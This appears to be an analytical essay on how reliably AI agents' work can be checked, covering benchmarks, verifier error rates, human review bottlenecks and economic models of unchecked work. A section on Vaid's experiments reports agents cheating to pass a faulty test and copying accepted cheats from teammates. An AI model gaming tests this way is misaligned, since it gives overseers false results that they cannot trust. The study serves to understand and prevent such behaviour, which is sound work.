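| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Detailed feedback arrives immediately at every step | 5.9 |
| Tools | Software can do the task without a graphical interface | 6.6 |
| Output | The task leaves a self-contained product that someone can grade | 6.6 |

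If S is the average of a task's eight scores, its index is

(S − 1) / 9 × 100

In an invented example, the model scores the task of matching a company's invoices with its bank payments at 9 for verification, 8 for simulation, 8 for observability, 6 for variability, 7 for decision depth, 8 for feedback, 7 for tools and 9 for output. The average is 7.75, so the index is (7.75 − 1) / 9 × 100, or 75.

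An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by how important workers say each task is. Computing and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, office and administrative occupations 53.2, and business and financial occupations 50.4. Construction occupations averaged 7.6. Data entry keyers had the highest score of any single occupation, at 76.1.

The gap between computing and office work is smaller than one might expect if software work were unusually well suited to this kind of training. But these averages count physical tasks as zero, so they also reflect how much of each occupation is digital.

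Verification had the second-lowest average of the eight dimensions, after variability. At least a quarter of the digital tasks scored 3 or lower on it, and at most a quarter scored 8 or higher. If a score of 8 or higher means a task has a dependable automatic check, then at most a quarter of digital tasks have one, or about 14% of all tasks. This is very rough, because a threshold of 7 would put the share of digital tasks at a quarter or more, and because the estimate counts tasks rather than working time.

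### Why the index is not a count of checkable tasks

Verification is only one of eight equally weighted scores, so a task can score high on the index without a good check. If the invoice task scored 2 for verification instead of 9, its index would fall only from 75 to 65, which is still above the average for computing. Such a task would be unusual, because most of the scores tend to rise and fall together. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give psychotherapy outcomes as their example of something professionals can't agree how to judge, and mental health counselors still score above the median occupation. The median is low because so many occupations involve physical work.

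The scoring instructions also count methods that the model rates as achievable within five years, including AI judges that grade against rubrics, so some high verification scores may reflect checks that nobody has built yet. Because the index is about training, a task can also score well because developers could prepare practice versions with known answers, even though a user with a new task has no known answer to check against.

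Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97. Their scores for individual tasks matched less closely, and GLM-5.3 gave digital tasks an average score of 59.6, compared with 52.0 from Gemini. The ranking of occupations is therefore more reliable than the scores needed to estimate how much work is checkable.

Agreement between the three models doesn't show that they are right, because their information about these jobs comes mainly from text and they could share errors about what a payroll clerk does all day. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave a comparison with actual automation for later research.

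*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na et al., 2026) sorted 12,464 task statements from knowledge-work occupations into 18 activities. The three largest, analysis, administration and design, together made up 34% of the statements. These three activities often end in a judgement or a plan, with no answer to compare it against.

Record-keeping, troubleshooting and carrying out set procedures made up 20%. These tasks often have something to check the result against, such as a source document, a written procedure or a machine that works again. The division is crude, since some analysis has a right answer and some repairs only hide a fault, but it suggests that a substantial minority of knowledge work is checkable.

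Another 11% of the statements described inspection and appraisal, in which people check something against a standard. Some of the work that agents might take over is therefore checking, and someone would need a way to tell whether the agents had checked well.

### Benchmarks that need human graders

How researchers grade AI on realistic office work is indirect evidence of which checks exist. They pay experts to judge work such as legal memos and sales presentations, which they would have little reason to do if software could judge it reliably.

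For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced professionals in 44 mostly digital occupations write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and involve files such as spreadsheets, slide decks, design drawings and videos.

For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and by models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts looked for mistakes, but also considered structure, style, appearance and relevance, which are hard to turn into a test.

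Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). But the model graded the AI's work by comparing it with a professional's finished version of the same task, and a user who delegates a task has no such version to give the agent. The experts also disagreed about which version was better often enough to suggest that much of this work lacks what Wei calls objective truth.

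Parts of these tasks do have a usable check. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and look for errors, it did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often. An agent can use the images to spot text running off a slide, but not to tell whether the slide makes the right argument.

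When GDPval launched in 2025, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since, so that score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. But even if 90% of an agent's reports were good enough, a user would still need a check to find the other 10%.

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, also relies on people to decide whether a client would accept the work.

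A task that people grade might still be one that could be checked automatically. A benchmark that covers 44 occupations needs a grading method that works for all of them, but a company that produces thousands of similar reports could justify building a rubric just for those.

### Questions, plans and reviews in software work

Software has more checks than any other field, but programmers also ask agents for things that no test covers. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) of JetBrains examined 4,782 sessions in which programmers used an agent in the company's code editors. They used a language model to sort about 14,000 user messages into 16 types.

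Bug fixes made up 25.9% of messages and new features 18.9%. Those two types make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular benchmark. In sessions with at least three user messages, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% asked how the project's own code worked. The rest included requests to plan a change, review code, reorganise it or run a command. Slinko and colleagues say it is unclear how to automatically verify a plan or a code review.

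Other collections of sessions show a different mix, but none consists mainly of requests for new code:

- In *SWE-chat* (2026), 18.2% of requests were for help understanding existing code or behavior, and only 12.1% were for new code.
- In *Programming by Chat* (2026), which covers 11,579 sessions, 4.0% of messages asked the AI to evaluate code, either by reviewing it or by watching it run. Another 6.9% concerned documentation, often plans and lists of requirements that a later AI session would work from.

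An error in one of those plans could affect everything the next session builds, and no compiler would catch it.

Some questions about code have checkable answers. Slinko and colleagues generated questions about open-source projects and kept only those whose answers a script could demonstrate when run in a clean copy of the project. Four models answered 70–83% of these questions correctly. The method excludes questions without observable evidence, such as why a programmer chose a particular design. Grading also required a reference answer prepared in advance and a model to judge whether the agent's answer matched it.

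These figures probably understate how much of agents' working time goes to checkable tasks. A question may take an agent a minute, while one feature request may take hours. People also have less reason to stay and chat when they can hand over a task completely, so a study of conversations will tend to miss the longest unsupervised runs. But a request to fix a bug doesn't always come with a test that shows whether the bug is gone.

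The labels are uncertain too. When three models sorted the same 100 sessions, any two of them agreed on 76% of messages on average.

### Which occupations delegate to agents

If checks limit delegation, people should delegate more in occupations where checks are common. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) analyzes about 888,000 skill files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A skill file tells an agent how to do a recurring job, so it shows that someone took the trouble to set up delegation. The paper measures how similar in meaning each file's description is to each O\*NET task, then averages the results for each occupation.

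Computer programmers ranked first, followed by software testers, management analysts and software developers. Mouth and jaw surgeons ranked last, and roofers and dental hygienists were also near the bottom.

The ranking correlated at 0.56 with an earlier version of the RL Feasibility Index, but at only 0.26 with a measure of how much people in each occupation use Claude. Delegation to agents therefore seems to follow trainability more closely than everyday AI use does.

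This fits the claim that checks matter, but much of the correlation could come from the divide between physical and digital work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index had a correlation of 0.91 with an older measure of exposure to AI across all tasks, but only 0.38 across digital tasks. Lee and colleagues did not report their correlation for digital tasks alone. People may also delegate trainable tasks simply because models do them well.

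Management analysts, who advise organisations on how to run better, are a possible counterexample because they rank third even though good advice is hard to verify. People may be delegating the checkable parts of that work, or delegating without a check. The ranking may also just reflect how much business language skill files contain.

Higher-paid occupations had higher delegation scores among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but lower scores among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the best-paid experts may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may have more freedom to decide whether to automate it. The first explanation would support the argument about checks, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

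The data are also strongly biased towards software, because programmers are most likely to post files on GitHub, but the main patterns reappeared in a separate collection from the Manus Skills Marketplace. Neither collection shows how often anyone ran these skills or whether a person looked at the results.

### Success that barely falls with task length

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from a large survey of ordinary text work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 language models 12,078 examples of tasks from across the US economy. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant a manager would accept it without edits. They also estimated how long the task would take a person.

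The models succeeded 60% of the time, and the rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, to 53%, when a task took people ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues found that success fell four times as steeply with task length in METR's data, which are mostly about software and research. At that rate, the same increase in length would reduce 60% to about 34%.

If long tasks are hardly riskier than short ones, mistakes may not build up much outside software, and long runs might need fewer checks. Mertens and colleagues considered whether errors in the time estimates could explain the flat curve. The estimates would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 at the median to account for the difference from METR, which the researchers consider implausible.

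These tasks take a person a long time, but they were short runs for the models. Each model received all the information it needed in one prompt and wrote a single answer of at most 700 words. It didn't have to find the right files, change them and then build on its changes for hours. A mistake in the first paragraph may spoil the second, but mistakes have much less room to build up than in BOBA-Bench's chains of 20 requests.

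The graders may also have missed more mistakes in the longer tasks. Suppose they caught every wrong answer to the short tasks but accepted 22% of the wrong answers to the long ones. The true success rate could then fall from 60% to 40% while the measured rate fell only to 53%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a person who spends a few minutes on an answer that represents 20 hours of analysis can't verify much of it.

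Models in the survey did not always do better in fields where checks are more common. They succeeded on 55.6% of computing tasks and 63.9% of office and administrative tasks, although computing scores higher on the RL Feasibility Index. This may be partly because the computing tasks were longer, averaging 20 hours compared with three. The models also had to give a single text answer, so they couldn't run their code and fix what failed, which is the main advantage of software work.

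For single pieces of text work, the survey weakens the argument. A user who wants one memo and will read it anyway has little reason to think a longer assignment is much more likely to fail. An unsupervised run is different because each step depends on the earlier ones. By late 2025 the best models succeeded on about 70% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, so an agent would complete five dependent tasks of that length only about 17% of the time. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030, which would raise that figure to 53–86%.

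## Scaling agent use with and without reliable checks

When one run of the best model is not enough, a user can run the agent again, put more agents on the task or have more reviewers look at the results. How much this helps depends on how well the available check separates right results from wrong ones.

### More attempts

If each attempt is correct with probability p, and a perfect check can recognise a correct result, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

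1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call this pass@k. With p at 20%, a single attempt usually fails, but 20 attempts succeed about 99% of the time.

A flawed check also accepts some wrong results. Let t be the share of correct results that it accepts, and f its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong results that it lets through. The share of accepted results that are correct is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

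Suppose a check accepts all correct results and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of an agent's attempts are correct, then 100 attempts produce 20 correct results, which all pass, and 80 wrong ones, of which 8 pass. So 20 of the 28 accepted results, or 71%, are correct. If 1% of attempts are correct, one correct result passes along with about ten wrong ones, and 9% of accepted results are correct.

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make an accepted result more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two effects. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that any one attempt passes, and the user picks at random among the results that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

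(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

For the same example check, this gives:

| Attempts | p = 20%, perfect check | p = 20%, flawed check | p = 1%, perfect check | p = 1%, flawed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 18% | 8% |
| 500 | Over 99% | 71% | 99% | 9% |

If the user wants 90% of accepted results to be correct, the check can accept at most 2.8% of wrong results when the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, and 0.11% when it succeeds on 1%. If the agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the limit is about one wrong result in 90,000. Running many attempts at a task the model rarely solves therefore requires a check that almost never accepts a wrong result. Lean, which checked the Navier–Stokes proof, is that reliable, but ordinary test suites are not.

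Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first drew attention to this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The benchmark's own tests determined which solutions were accepted, and a much larger set of tests showed which of those were correct. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted solutions were wrong.

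When each correct solution was assigned a value and each accepted wrong one a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a wrong solution is more likely to pass the checks before a correct one appears. When the penalty for a wrong solution was larger than the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

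### Why extra attempts and judges repeat mistakes

The formulas assume that p is the same for every task, which makes repeated attempts look better than they are. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts. It solved only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

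With thousands of attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems. But accuracy stayed near 43% when the most common answer was chosen, because the correct answer was often not the most common one.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much a second model helps. Adding Gemma-7B to Llama gained 1.6 percentage points, but would have gained 5 if their failures had been independent. Iyengar examined the results of 175 agent systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that 26 of its 500 software faults were ones no system fixed.

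Extra AI judges have the same weakness. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine judgements raised the success rate by 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from. Whether another judge is worth adding therefore depends on the task, and Iyengar recommends testing this on a small sample with known answers.

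A check can lower an agent's success rate when the agent has only one attempt. One agent fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without a check, but only 25.1% when a model had to approve each fix, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

Most of the models in these experiments are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model raises p, which raises the share of accepted results that are correct. But its mistakes also seem harder to catch. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

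A stronger model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often, even though Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 97% of its accepted programs are then correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 88% of its accepted programs are correct. The strong model is still the better choice, but a user who measured the tests' false acceptance rate with an older model can't assume that the rate is the same for a newer one.

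Even with better checks, an agent still needs a capable model. On a set of competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests rarely accepted wrong programs, but none of the three models ever solved most of the problems.

### Where a long run needs its checks

The position of the check also affects how many attempts a long task takes. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and whenever a perfect check finds a mistake, the agent returns to the last point that passed and tries again. The table shows how many steps the agent would take on average, including repeats:

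| Success rate per step | Check only at the end | Check every five steps | Check every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 56 | 26 | 21 |
| 80% | 1,735 | 61 | 25 |

With only a final check, the agent has to get all 20 steps right in a single attempt. This can still be affordable when computing power is cheap and the agent is reliable. When the agent is less reliable, checking along the way saves far more work than any plausible number of extra agents could do. Checking every five steps provides most of the saving, as long as each check covers everything done so far.

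### Dividing work among agents

Several agents can also work on different parts of one task, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of parts that must be right. If 16 agents each have a 95% chance of getting their part right, the chance that all 16 are right is 44%. Someone or something also has to check that the parts work together.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites CooperBench, a benchmark of more than 600 collaborative coding tasks. On average, agents were about 30% less successful when they shared two tasks than when one agent did both. They communicated poorly, departed from their agreements, and made wrong assumptions about what their partners were doing.

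Bhati concludes that teams of agents need explicit rules about which agent owns which part, a shared record of the project's state, a way to resolve conflicts, and a coordinator that can decide whose evidence counts. The C compiler project worked with less structure, but only while much of the coordination came from its many small tests.

### How cheating spreads through a team

Sharing results can also make agents' mistakes less independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by cheating to pass it.

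When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submitted code and whether it was accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

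Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. When a cheat had been recorded as accepted, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, probably because acceptance had looked like permission. But even a rejected cheat showed other agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

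The behaviour partly carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first. Starting a fresh session often hurts agents by erasing useful memories, but here it reduced cheating by removing the example of the accepted cheat.

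In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated when the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. But when a warning came after a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated.

These results don't show how often cheating would spread in ordinary projects. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass. Most of the detailed experiments also used a single small model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Another study that Vaid cites found the older Claude Opus 4.7 more prone to copying cheats than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

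The results suggest that adding more agents does not make up for a weak check. If one agent finds a flaw in the tests and the others can read its work, they may all deliver the same wrong result. A harness can reduce this risk by keeping rejected work out of the shared record and by letting agents report a faulty test without failing the task.

### People as the check

When only a person can judge the work, that person's time limits how many agents are useful. A reviewer who clears ten changes a day can keep up with two agents that each produce five a day. With 100 such agents, 490 of each day's 500 changes are left waiting for review.

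Automatic checks raise the limit if they settle some changes without the reviewer. If a reviewer can handle R changes a day and automatic checks settle a share a of all changes, the total is

R / (1 − a)

If one person can review 10 changes a day and automatic checks handle 80% of all changes, the limit rises to 50 changes a day. The other 20% are probably harder than average, though, and if each takes the reviewer twice as long, the limit is 25. The automatic checks also have to be right. If they accept 40 changes a day and 5% of those are wrong, two faulty changes get through unreviewed every day.

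In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Gəruslu (2026) argues that AI speeds up code production while people's capacity to review code stays limited, so productivity can fall once reviewing the code takes more effort than generating it saves. Gəruslu also describes the fatigue of choosing between many plausible suggestions. The article contains no measurements of its own and draws on eight sources, mostly blog posts and similar writing by practitioners.

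Better evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With autonomous agents added to earlier AI tools, developers recorded 180% more code changes. But according to MIT Sloan, they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other.

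In a standard production function, this implies a strong limit on output. If AI and human effort start with equal weight, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, so these figures aren't forecasts.

Review is only one possible bottleneck. Developers also have to decide what to build, combine changes and find users. The study found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total app use, and better code review alone would not fix that.

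Agents' changes may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If the extra rounds took proportionally more time, a reviewer who cleared ten changes written by people in a day would clear about nine written by agents. This difference is small compared with the growth in the number of changes.

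### Whether reviewers are looking less closely

Reviewers who can't keep up may delay reviews, skip some changes or look at each one less carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 changes that agents proposed to open-source projects. AI alone reviewed most of the rest, and people took part in reviewing about 16% of all the changes.

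In projects with both agent and human changes, 71% of the agents' changes received a review, compared with 65% of the human ones. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones, but their role differed. On agents' changes, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human changes. Reviewers of agents' changes were often directing repairs to the code as well as judging it.

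*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes over seven months in 2025. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had become used to approving agents' code as their workload grew.

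Yu and colleagues' data would fit about as well if the agents' code had improved during those months, giving reviewers good reason to approve more of it and comment less. Approval of human changes fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but that could also happen if only the agents improved. The study had no measure of code quality that could separate the two explanations.

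Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025 more than half of the agents' changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards the rate for human changes, about 14%. However, 40.1% of agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human changes.

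That developer knows what the agent was supposed to do, but may share its misunderstanding of the task. Agarwal and colleagues show that agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

So far there is little sign that limited review has filled popular open-source projects with bad code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' changes to such projects needed no more follow-up work per line than human changes and did not show signs of security problems more often. But people may have given the agents well-defined tasks, and some damage takes longer to appear. The paper also warns that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck.

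### An economic model of unchecked work

If people can't review everything, companies have to decide whether to use the unchecked work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (February 2026) model this decision with two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. In simplified form, the cost to verify it is

w × T / S

Here w is an expert's wage, T is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. Agents take over a task when the cost to automate is lower than the human wage. People can afford to check it when the cost to verify is within the budget B. These two conditions divide work into four zones, shown here with invented examples:

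| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: porting a well-tested library | Runaway Risk Zone: writing a ten-year business plan |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: fixing a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: leading a company through a crisis |

Suppose B is 200, the wage is 100 and the expert's experience is 2. A task whose outcome appears after one unit of time costs 50 to verify, which is affordable. If the outcome takes 20 units, verification costs 1,000, and the task falls in the Runaway Risk Zone if an agent can do it cheaply. Cheaper agents make more tasks cheap to automate, but that alone does not make those tasks cheaper to verify.

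Companies may use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone because other people bear part of the cost of mistakes. Suppose an agent saves a company $100 on a task and has a 5% chance of causing $4,000 of harm, an expected harm of $200. If the company pays for only a quarter of the harm, its expected cost is $50, so it can expect to gain $50 by using the agent unchecked. The expected net loss to everyone affected, including the company, is $100.

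Now suppose a check costing $80 would prevent every failure. The company would gain only $20 with the check, so it prefers to go without. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, it would lose $100 by running the agent unchecked, so it would buy the check. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore recommend liability rules and mandatory insurance, which raise the amount companies are willing to spend on checking.

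Catalini, Hui and Wu's model also predicts that verification will become more expensive, because people learn to check work by doing that work themselves. If agents did half of the routine work that trains beginners, and no other practice replaced it, experience in the model would eventually fall by half, and verification would cost twice as much at the same wage. They suggest that simulated practice could make up for the lost experience.

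### Whether checking stays tied to human time

The model's main conclusion depends on the assumption that checking can't grow as fast as computing power. This is false for software tests, proof checkers and comparisons with an existing program, because a company can run more of them by buying more computers. But the model defines a check as part of execution once it can be measured, as a unit test can, and defines human verification as only the checking that nobody can measure.

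This definition makes the assumption safer but less informative, because human verification will always look scarce if checks stop counting as verification once they are automated. The model doesn't estimate how quickly the checking left to humans will shrink, which is what matters in practice. It does include one reason to expect shrinkage, since experts who correct agents' work produce training data that later helps automate the same judgement.

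The formula also counts waiting as labour. Catalini, Hui and Wu justify this by arguing that an expert who approves a long-term plan remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. That may be true of a venture capitalist, but slow feedback can delay an agent without taking up an expert's time. A website can run a month-long A/B test with very little human attention, and one person can wait for hundreds of such tests at once.

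The model allows AI to check AI at a cost that falls towards zero, but adds a large penalty on the grounds that the agent and the checker share blind spots, so the cheap check creates false confidence. The evidence supports including a penalty. In BOBA-Bench, the GPT models accepted their own wrong code more often than code by other models, and many wrong mathematics answers fooled most of Iyengar's judges. But Catalini, Hui and Wu assume the size of the penalty rather than estimate it, and the judges' improvement on GPQA suggests that it varies widely between tasks.

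*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, and that companies that keep mandatory human review will lose the benefit of faster coding. It also says that human review "provides no genuine assurance" in such a system.

The paper is right that human review is a weak check when one tired person approves hundreds of changes, and that a fixed number of reviewers can't keep up with a growing number of agents. But this doesn't show that agents are ready to replace human reviewers, since even the best AI reviewer missed most of the hard-to-spot mistakes in BOBA-Bench. Later models may do much better, but companies could test them on known mistakes before removing the human reviewers.

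### Alternatives to checking everything

Companies have never checked everything their employees do, and they can manage agents with many of the same methods.

One approach is to review a random sample of the changes. A reviewer who examines 300 of them and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. This holds whether the agents made 3,000 changes or three million, so the reviewer's work doesn't need to grow with the number of agents. At ten changes a day, the review takes 30 working days.

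Rare errors are much harder to rule out. Showing that fewer than one change in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 sampled changes with no errors. At ten a day, that is 300 working days, by which time the user has probably switched to a newer model with a different error rate. Sampling also doesn't reveal which of the unexamined changes are wrong. It works for deciding whether to trust an agent with address corrections, but it works poorly when a single error could be a disaster.

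Reviewers can improve on random sampling by spending their time where mistakes would do the most harm. Bhati suggests that a risky change might need independent tests, security checks and approval from the code's owner, while a change to documentation could need far less. This requires a reliable way to recognise risky changes, because a dangerous change misjudged as safe may get too little review.

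Insurance replaces some checking with payment for the damage. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect companies to sell insured results instead of just the agents' work. But an insurer has to know roughly how often agents fail to set a price, so someone still has to collect evidence about failures. Insurers also depend on most customers not having a loss at the same time, which is doubtful if thousands of companies use the same flawed model.

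Mistakes do less damage when they are easy to reverse. A company can give a new version of its program to 1% of users first, watch for problems, and go back to the old version if any appear. A fault that would cost $100,000 a day across all users then costs about $1,000 a day. This works only for faults that show up quickly, because the users serve as the check. Nobody can reverse a leak of private data. Reversal also becomes harder as agents build on the faulty change, as HumanLayer found when it abandoned its whole project.

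Some work can simply tolerate errors. Using the scoring method of Stroebl and colleagues, suppose a correct result is worth 1 and an accepted wrong one costs c. If q is the share of accepted results that are correct, using them pays on average when

c < q / (1 − q)

In the example with a 10% false acceptance rate, q was 71% for the more capable agent. Its accepted results are worth using if the harm from a wrong one is less than 2.5 times the value of a correct one. For the agent with a 1% success rate, the harm must be less than a tenth of that value. This may be true of ideas for an advertisement, where a bad idea wastes a few seconds of reading, but it is rarely true of changes to a payment system.

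These methods work better for many separate results than for a single long run, in which each step relies on earlier ones. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps, and a reviewer catches and corrects every mistake in a random fifth of the steps, 4% of steps still contain an uncorrected mistake. The run becomes more likely than not to contain one after 17 steps, compared with 14 without review.
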